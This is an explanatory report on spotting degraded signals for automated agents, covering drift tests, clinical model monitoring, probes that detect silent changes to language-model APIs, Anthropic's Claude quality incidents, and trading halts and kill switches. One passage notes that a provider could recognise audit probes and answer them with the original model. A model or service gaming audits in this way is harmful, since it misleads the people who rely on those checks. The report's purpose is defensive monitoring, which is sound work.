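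The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better. It gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, and it flagged up to 90% of days when Singh shifted people's ages. But a test at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even when it checks only one input, so the low false alarm rate may not carry over to other data. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, had few false alarms but missed almost all the shifts at its default settings.

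Even a correct drift alert doesn't mean that the signal has become less accurate. The shop's forecasts will be higher in December than in the reference period, and they may be just as good. Harm can also occur without drift. If visitors start buying elsewhere, the forecasts can keep exactly the same distribution while the orders based on them become wrong.

### Drift alerts in hospitals

Williams and colleagues trained a model on two years of visits to an Australian emergency department to predict which patients would be admitted, then ran it on records from the next six years. The population stability index (PSI) for the patient's main complaint was above the alert threshold of 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. AUROC averaged 0.875 over those six years, slightly better than the 0.860 in the training period, so anyone using the model to rank patients could have ignored the alerts. Anyone using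 it to plan beds would have needed to heed them, because the gap between predicted and actual admissions ranged from 0.5 beds a day in the best quarter to 13.1 in the worst.

An alert that is on in almost every quarter can't help the bed planner either. It is almost as likely to be on in a good quarter as in a bad one, so seeing it barely changes the odds that the signal has degraded.

Different accuracy measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has degraded. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* examines a model that predicts low blood sugar and finds that when readings drifted upwards, AUROC rose but the model caught a smaller share of the dangerous episodes.

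Drift alerts were more informative in Toronto. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. The monitor compares distributions of the model's outputs, so it can run before outcomes are known. It detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It also found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020, so a long comparison window can hide a short disturbance.

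Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they detected lowered at least one of two accuracy measures. But they chose which events to examine, so the study doesn't show how often the monitor would raise an alarm in an ordinary month. Other alerts have identified shifts that were real but harmless. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes one that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, detected in the values of a blood test. The test was one of 48 inputs to a model of hospitalization risk and carried too little weight to matter, though a similar shift in a more important input could have changed the risk scores.

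The largest study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), shows how an alert can point to the wrong cause. It examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for over five million people. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or went into hospital within 90 days fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 14.3% for 2020 scores. Nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably by then, but the decline was just as large when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without them.

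A simpler explanation that fits their figures is that deaths and hospital stays became rarer among all patients, falling from 3.76% to 2.97%. The score still picked out about 48% of the people affected, and it always flagged a tenth of patients, so the share of correct flags had to fall in proportion (18.3% × 2.97 / 3.76 = 14.5%). The timing also fits, because the share had already dropped to 15.7% for the 2019 scores, and most of the inputs shifted only in the following year. A monitor on the inputs would have missed most of the decline, and its alarm would have pointed to the wrong cause for the rest.

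None of these studies measures what share of alerts coincided with a loss of accuracy, so there is no general hit rate. A drift alert is best used to prompt a quick check of some outcomes, for example by having a clinician review 30 recent cases. Acting on the alert alone can increase errors even when the alert is correct. In simulations with artificial data, *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) reset a model whenever a detector raised an alarm. This clearly helped on one data set, but in some settings on another, runs with a correct alarm had more errors than runs with no alarm.

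### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. If these probabilities are well calibrated, their average estimates the model's accuracy before any outcomes are known. But calibration is often the first thing to degrade. A degraded forecast whose stated confidence stayed at 90% would never trigger an alarm based on this average.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use confidence in a way that needs a weaker assumption. They study image classifiers that software keeps adjusting to new pictures without knowing the right labels. Applied to the shop, their method works as follows:

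1. Take old forecasts with known outcomes and choose a confidence level that best separates wrong forecasts from right ones. Flag every forecast below it.
2. Measure how many of the old forecasts were flagged but right. Suppose it is 5%.
3. Count the share of new forecasts that fall below the level, and subtract the 5%. The result is an estimate of the lowest error rate consistent with the flags.
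4. Sound the alarm when this minimum is clearly above the original error rate plus a tolerance, for example 10% plus 5 points.

"Clearly" means that a lower confidence limit on the minimum exceeds an upper limit on the threshold. Like the betting-based tests, these limits stay valid however often the agent checks. The method assumes that the share of new forecasts that are flagged but right is no larger than the old 5% plus the share that are wrong but unflagged. Four cases show what this does and doesn't protect against:

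| State of the forecast | Flagged | Estimated minimum error | True error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 12% | 7% | 10% | No |
| Degraded, with lower confidence | 35% | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| Degraded, with unchanged confidence | 12% | 7% | 40% | No |
| Healthy, with lower confidence | 35% | 30% | 10% | Yes |

The false alarm in the last row occurs because the assumption doesn't hold there. The alarm also misses the degradation in the third row, even though that row satisfies the assumption. The guarantee therefore limits only false alarms, and the alarm can miss a signal that is wrong with full confidence.

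In tests with four ways of adapting the classifiers, the alarm went off within 25 steps when Schirmer and colleagues added heavy noise to the pictures, and it did not go off on unchanged ones. Nor did it go off on satellite images for which errors rose but remained within the tolerance. It did go off when a classifier had collapsed and was giving every picture the same label. A naive version that treated low confidence as error failed to detect the decline in all but one case.

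The test has three limits for an agent that relies on someone else's model. First, its assumption mostly held for classifiers that kept adapting, but failed throughout the heavy-noise test for one that stayed fixed, and an outside supplier's model may well be fixed. Second, checking the assumption requires outcomes, which the agent lacks. Third, the test tracks average error since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly after a long healthy period. After 1,000 healthy orders, the shop's average forecast error would take another 200 degraded orders even to reach 15%, while the CUSUM on outcomes raises an alarm after about 22. Restarting the test at intervals would shorten this delay but allow more false alarms.

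Other label-free estimates have the same two weaknesses. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-rays, notes that they can fail when a shift affects the substitute measure but not the errors, or the errors but not the measure.

### Independent sources and shared failures

Comparing a signal with another source can expose an error that looks plausible and was reported with high confidence. If two forecasts of the same quantity differ widely, at least one is wrong. But agreement is reassuring only if the sources would fail independently.

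Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of sending a degraded forecast. If their faults are independent, both forecasts are degraded 0.25% of the time. Now suppose both suppliers buy the same weather data, and faults in that data, which occur 1% of the time, cause a fifth of each supplier's degraded forecasts. Both forecasts are then degraded about 1.2% of the time, more than four times as often.

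Bad weather data also tends to push both forecasts in the same direction, so they agree while they are wrong. If separate faults always cause disagreement and the shared fault never does, agreement lowers the probability of a degraded forecast from 5% to about 1.1%. Adding more suppliers that use the same weather data can't bring it below 1%, the probability of the shared fault.

Boeing's 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. But MCAS, a program that pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, read only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. Five months later, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed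 346 people.

In both cases the second sensor gave a very different reading. Boeing had designed a warning for such disagreements, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The revised MCAS compares the sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing two sensors can't identify the faulty one, but it is enough here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Two sources are likewise enough for an agent with a safe fallback, but an agent that must keep using the signal needs a third to determine which source is wrong.

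Majority voting among three signals fails if two of them share a fault. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle after take-off from Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the one working sensor because it disagreed with the other two, and then pushed the nose down. The plane lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

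Software sources can share a fault without looking related. Two assistants with different names may run on the same language model, and two price feeds may take their data from the same exchange. Mirror's validators were separate operators, but several ran the same outdated software. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes using an ensemble of models to check a brain-bleed detector case by case, because labeling every scan takes radiologists too much work. Such a check is weaker if the models were trained on similar scans. An operator should trace each source back to its data, model and host before counting it as independent.

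### Probes of language-model services

A *probe* is a test query with a known correct answer or a previously recorded one. Known answers let probes measure accuracy directly, though only on the questions asked. A probe with only a recorded answer can show whether the source has changed. Recorded answers take much less work to use, because the best query for detecting a change may have no right answer.

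The difficulty with language models is that the same model can answer the same query differently each time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, get around this by using more than the answer. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records these logarithms. They fluctuate from one request to the next, so it repeats the query and compares averages from two periods:

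*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|

Here *ā*ᵢ and *b̄*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens seen. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.3, −1.6 and −3.5 to −0.6, −1.0 and −3.5, *S* is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.3. To judge whether *S* is unusually large, the test shuffles all the responses between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an *S* at least as large.

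Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions and $146 for an earlier test that compares longer responses. The cheapest method was also the most accurate on a benchmark of slightly altered models, with an AUROC of 0.915 against 0.878 and 0.670 for the other two. It could often detect a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for over four months. They had no record of true changes, so they used a strict rule that flagged a change only when *S* between two adjacent 24-hour windows exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might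 expect to be stable. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A newer method, B3IT, needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for *border inputs*, queries for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. Let Δ be the gap between the model's scores for the two tokens and *T* the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The leading token's share of the probability is then

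1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/*T*))

At a tie, Δ is 0 and each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model moves Δ to 0.01, the favored token's share at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, too little to notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, and the other token almost never appears. If Δ had started at 1, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect for tied inputs and ever harder for the others.

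To find border inputs, B3IT sends many short queries three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such queries and later compares them with three new answers to each. Three identical answers to one query are weak evidence that the model has changed, since an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. It does so for all five queries only about once in 1,000 times.

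| | Log probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must return | Token probabilities | Text only |
| Endpoints where it worked | 23% of 710 | 78% of 131 |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Field test | 189 endpoints, hourly, over four months | 53 endpoints, daily, 23 days |
| Changes found | 37 | 8 |

The numbers of changes aren't comparable, because the endpoints, periods and alarm rules differ. At least one of B3IT's eight changes was real, since the provider's public log shows that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. Two more changes came from other providers and may be related to a similar redirection, so users who compared those two providers with each other might have seen no disagreement.

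Both methods detect change, but they don't show whether it is for the worse. An upgrade triggers them as easily as a fault, and one change found by log probability tracking appears to have altered only how the provider split text into tokens. An alarm should therefore lead to a test on questions with known answers. For a drop as large as the shop's, Wald's test would need only about ten questions. For a drop in accuracy from 80% to 77%, an ordinary comparison needs roughly 2,800 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

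A provider could also recognize the probes and answer them with the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using ordinary user questions, each sent only once. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the same public model, scores the provider's answer, and ranks it among the copy's own answers. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test shows whether the provider is serving the advertised model, which is more useful than knowing only that something changed, but it works only for models the auditor can run.

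### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models got worse during two separate periods, and both times users noticed before the company's tests detected the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) trace the declines to six changes. The last three affected Claude Code, a programming agent, and two related products.

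| Introduced | What went wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | From 4 September |
| 25 August 2025 | A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens appear, such as Thai characters in English answers | 2 September |
| 25–26 August 2025 | New code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token | 4 and 12 September |
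| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to reduce delays | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | After an idle hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | 20 April |

The August 2025 routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread requests across servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic the 2026 changes affected.

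Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because their results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them reproduce the problem. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected the increase with that day's routine change.

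In 2026 the tests did not match the real product. Many staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from engineers who tried to reproduce it. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of testing. Weeks of testing showed no harm from the limit on answer length, but one evaluation in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop.

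After the first incident, Anthropic built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the fast, approximate token selection with an exact version. These measures didn't prevent the second incident, whose causes were in the product around the model. Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the exact public build, run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality.

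Outside probes would also have had difficulty detecting these faults. With 0.8% of traffic affected, an hourly probe would reach a faulty server about once in five days, and one odd reply hardly changes a daily average. Yet a user whose requests kept going to that server would have received bad answers all day. In 2026 the API that outside developers use to reach the models was unaffected, so probes sent there would have found nothing wrong. A probe has to follow the same path as the agent's real requests, with the same product, instructions and session length, and sometimes after the same idle hour.

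An operator can also monitor how the agent itself behaves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. This measure does not depend on knowing outcomes, and it covers faults anywhere between the model and the user. However, it can also change because users bring different tasks. Laurenzo's audit was also retrospective, examining a decline that users had already noticed. To use such a measure as an alarm, an operator would have to choose it and its threshold in advance, and learn how much it normally varies from months when the agent worked well.

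## Trading halts and kill switches

Anthropic's faults in 2026 got past code review, automated tests and the company's own staff. Monitors will always miss some degraded signals, so an operator also needs stops that work without a diagnosis. Financial markets have several, triggered by consequences such as a steep fall in prices or a sudden surge of orders. They work the same way whether the cause is a false headline, a broken program or real bad news, so they can also halt trading when there is no fault.

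These stops can act on the market, on a firm's outgoing orders or through the firm's emergency controls. The table compares the main types in US and EU rules.

| Stop | Trigger | Who triggers it | Open orders | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Data processors, automatically | Most stay in place, and traders can cancel them | Auctions after at least 15 minutes, or the next day after a 20% fall |
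| Single-stock price band (US) | The best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | The stock's main exchange | Most stay in place, and traders can cancel them | An auction after at least five minutes |
| Pre-trade limit (US) | A new order would break a limit | The broker's software | The software rejects the new order and leaves earlier ones alone | The next order within the limits goes through |
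| Kill function (EU) | An emergency, as the firm judges it | The firm's staff | The firm cancels some or all of them | The firm decides |

### Market-wide circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US stocks when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out three levels. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Each level can take effect only once a day, so after a 7% halt the index can cross that level again without triggering another halt.

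No one has to decide to halt trading. According to Cboe's *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025), the processors that combine prices from all the exchanges monitor the index and send the halt message, and each exchange then halts its listed stocks.

During a halt, NYSE cancels hidden orders in the stocks it lists, keeps most others and lets traders cancel or change them. Trading resumes with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. On two of NYSE's exchanges, the auction price must fall within a set range. If it doesn't, the exchange widens the range and tries again five minutes later. Cboe also keeps most orders by default, but a trading firm can arrange in advance for Cboe to cancel them as soon as a halt begins. That option suits an automated trader because market conditions have changed since its program placed the orders, and the program may not be working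 well enough to cancel them.

Cboe also reopens some products only after the ones they depend on. A fund that tracks one stock stays closed until that stock has reopened, then has its own auction about five minutes later, so the fund's traders have a live price to work from.

### Price bands on single stocks

Price bands limit how far one stock can move within a few minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current rules, known as limit up–limit down. Each band surrounds a reference price, which is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, the band extends 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and some bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

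A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the stock enters a *limit state*, and traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw the offer. If they do neither, the main exchange pauses the stock for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses. Almost nine in ten limit states ended within 15 seconds, so a very short first response avoided most of the longer stops. The committee concluded that the bands need no adjustment, but its figures count the stops without measuring whether they helped.

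Because the reference price moves, the price band can miss a steady decline. A large stock that falls by 1% every minute stays only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, or about 4% below the reference price if that is slow to update. It never reaches the 5% band, yet it loses 45% of its value in an hour. The market-wide breaker does not have this weakness, because it measures from the previous day's close. An agent that compares a signal only with the signal's recent average can miss a slow decline in the same way.

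Overnight trading needs different price bands because there are fewer traders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., planned to start on 6 December 2026. The bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., because evening news can make the close stale. They run from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $100 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. is at $90, it can trade between $72 and $120 overnight.

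When a stock hits an overnight price band, its main exchange may halt it, but the halt is not automatic. A halted stock stays closed until the overnight session ends, and exchanges reject new orders in the meantime. The SEC's reason is that more buyers and sellers will probably be present in the next session. In effect, the halt lasts until useful information is likely to arrive.

### Limits on outgoing orders

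Market halts protect everyone from a falling price, but they do little to stop one firm from sending bad orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains what the checks must block:

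- orders that would take a customer past its credit limit, or the broker past its own capital limit
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged singly or over a short period
- apparent duplicates

The checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps carry out the order. They apply whether a person types the order or a program generates it.

The rule sets no dollar limits. Each broker chooses its own, and the SEC staff expect the broker to be able to show why it chose those limits and how they limit its losses. The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" over the checks, with narrow exceptions for some legal-compliance checks. Only the broker can change a credit limit during the day, so a customer whose program has reached its limit can't raise it.

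A firm can have trading limits that are ineffective. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists failings that include unreasonable limits and price checks that omit some order types. Some firms also let an exchange set their limits, or used a vendor's checks without understanding how they worked.

### Kill functions

A kill switch immediately stops an automated system's actions, regardless of the system's own output. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention kill switches by name, but EU law does. RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018, requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

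RTS 6 leaves the firm to decide when to use its kill function and doesn't prescribe a numerical trigger. The firm's compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, which gives those people a chance to act in time.

RTS 6 also requires an automatic stop for programs that repeat themselves. The firm sets a maximum number of times a strategy can run, after which the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit does not depend on prices or signals. A program that has run 10,000 times when it normally runs 50 is probably faulty, even if each order looks reasonable.

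Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If a program has bought one stock and was about to sell a related one to offset the risk, killing it then leaves the firm holding the first stock without the offsetting sale. The firm therefore needs a plan for whatever the program leaves unfinished.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how one of Knight's programs traded out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

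The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held the code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it from sending more orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

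In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the server without the new code began sending orders continuously.

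Knight's staff looked for the cause while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. By the time the orders stopped, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

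Knight had a $2 million position limit on the internal account that received the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The position grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, a connected limit would have blocked further orders within a second.

A hard stop at $2 million might have been too strict for everyday use, since the account also held positions from other sources. But a much looser limit of $500 million for the whole firm would still have helped. If the position had grown at the average rate, the limit would have taken effect after about three and a half minutes. The loss by then would have been about $35 million, if it was proportional to the position.

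The SEC also points to a check that needs no dollar figure, which is to compare the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. Knight had a limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not cover these 212 orders. Knight's main risk screen showed positions without their limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for strategies that lost too much, but SMARS had nothing similar.

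Knight's fault was internal. The customers' orders were genuine and the market prices were correct, so the case is evidence about how to stop an agent, not how to detect a bad feed. A smaller loss at Knight is more relevant to detection. In October 2011 a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend exercise after the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Among other changes, Knight made that system stop quoting prices after its first trade. But the SEC found that Knight fixed only that specific problem and did not review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data.

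Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### A false headline and a missing feed

On 23 April 2013, trading programs worked as designed, but a news source was compromised. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost almost 1%, or roughly $136 billion, in about three minutes, then recovered within minutes once the news agency and the White House denied the report. Many observers blamed programs that scan headlines. The speed of the fall supports that explanation, although people also sold, and other programs probably reacted to the falling prices without reading the message.

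The post came from a trusted agency's real account, so checking the sender would not have exposed it. The fall was far too small to trigger a market-wide halt. A position limit would have capped how much a program could sell, but would not have kept the program from selling at the bottom. Checking a second source would have helped, since no other agency was reporting explosions. A program that waits for confirmation will act late when the news is true, so it makes sense to wait longest before the largest trades.

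KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted* describes a network fault on 15 October 2026 at Nasdaq's site in Carteret, New Jersey, that caused intermittent gaps in the price feeds for its three US stock exchanges. The fault affected both the primary "A" feed and the secondary "B" feed because both came from Carteret. Nasdaq told clients to switch to a feed from Chicago and request any data they had missed. According to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常*, Nasdaq announced at 2:25 p.m., about three hours after its first alert, that the feeds were back to normal, and a spokesperson said trading was unaffected.

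This fault was much easier to handle than the false headline because Nasdaq announced it and a program could detect the missing data. But trading continued, so no market halt protected a program whose prices were incomplete. The program had to pause or switch feeds by itself, and a firm that treated A and B as independent backups would have found that neither worked.

### Four tests of market halts

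The strongest case for a trading halt is a five-second pause on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". A heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused it. According to the US regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. One recovery can't show that the pause caused it. Five seconds is too short for people to reconsider anything, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by interrupting programs that were selling to one another and letting new buy orders arrive.

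Many individual stocks kept falling that afternoon. Trading firms had set their programs to pause after extreme price moves, partly so that staff could check whether the data was right. Each pause made sense for the individual firm, but when many firms withdrew at once, few buyers remained, and some shares traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Pausing the whole market avoids this imbalance because buyers and sellers stop at the same time.

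Single-stock pauses also caused problems on 24 August 2015, when US share prices plunged at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks but trade as a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by trading one against the other. With some of the stocks paused or not yet open, dealers could not value the baskets reliably, and several funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The exchanges later coordinated their reopening procedures.

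Stopping one market can thus remove a signal that another depends on. This happened on a smaller scale on 9 March 2020, when stock-index futures reached their overnight loss limit, which distorted the prices that traders rely on before the stock market opens (Fortune, 2020). Chainlink's floor price for LUNA similarly protected the source but misled the programs that used the price.

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index took over two hours of trading to fall 5%, then about six minutes after the halt to reach 7%. On 7 January, it fell 5% in about 12 minutes and reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

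The two thresholds were very close together, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to hurry. But investors were also worried about the currency and about the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Sell orders may also have built up during the halt, and two bad days are too few to tell these causes apart.

The US breaker did better in March 2020, when the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days and did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. A strategist quoted in Fortune after the first halt said it allowed people to "step back and re-assess what they're doing". A working group of exchanges and other firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members had designed and operated the system, and nobody could observe how the same days would have gone without halts.

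### The magnet effect

China's experience fits the theory of a *magnet effect*, in which trading speeds up as a halt approaches and makes the halt more likely. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) gives one version, in which traders sell before a halt starts because they fear that they won't be able to sell during it.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), show that the effect can arise even when every investor is rational and well informed about the rules. Their model has optimists, who borrow to buy more shares, and pessimists, who lend to them. It works as follows:

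1. During a halt nobody can sell, so an investor with debts could be ruined if bad news arrives before trading resumes.
2. As the halt approaches, the optimists therefore sell shares to repay their debts.
3. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will do so only at a price that looks fair to them.
4. Everyone can foresee this, so the price falls and becomes more volatile even before the threshold is close.

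The effect is stronger when the pessimists own little of the market, so a breaker can do the most harm when nearly everyone is confident. As a rough illustration, suppose optimists value a share at $100, pessimists value it at $90, and the normal price is the average weighted by wealth. If pessimists hold half the wealth, the price drops from $95 to $90 at the halt. If they hold only 5%, it drops from $99.50 to $90.

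Real data are harder to interpret because a price close to a threshold is more likely to reach it than one far away, with or without a magnet effect. To demonstrate the effect, a researcher has to show that the price moves towards the threshold faster than it would if the threshold did not exist.

Evidence is mixed on whether prices accelerate as they approach a price limit, which is known as the magnet effect. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that under Taiwan's daily price limits, prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit leads to an auction lasting a few minutes. One plausible reason for the difference is that Spanish traders had little to fear from such a short interruption, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

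*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examines the single-stock pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends, gave traders time to reassess and helped them settle on a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

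Overall, the evidence supports short pauses with an orderly auction more than long closures. It gives no reason to expect a halt to help if nothing useful happens during it.

### Lessons for a single agent

The magnet effect depends on traders racing one another to sell before a halt. If the shop's agent stops following its demand forecast, customers don't rush to the shop and the forecast doesn't get worse. The shop can therefore set a tight threshold without worrying that the threshold will cause its own breach. But a pause alone won't fix the forecast. During a trading halt, other buyers can help the market find a better price, whereas a faulty forecast will still be faulty after 15 minutes unless someone checks it or the supplier repairs it.

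Exposure limits carry over to automated agents almost unchanged. Venus Protocol lent about $13.5 million against LUNA at a false price. A $2 million cap on total lending against that coin would have limited the loss to $2 million, however wrong the price became and however long the team took to notice. The cap has to cover total lending as well as each loan, because a borrower can split a large loan into many small ones. It should also be set outside the agent, so that a faulty or manipulated agent can't raise it, just as Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to keep such limits out of their customers' control.

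If the shop blocked any order more than twice as large as last year's biggest, the cap would stop a forecast that added a zero to every figure. But a degraded forecast can be wrong without ever suggesting an unusual quantity. The shop needs the CUSUM on errors to detect that, and the cap limits the damage until the CUSUM raises an alarm.

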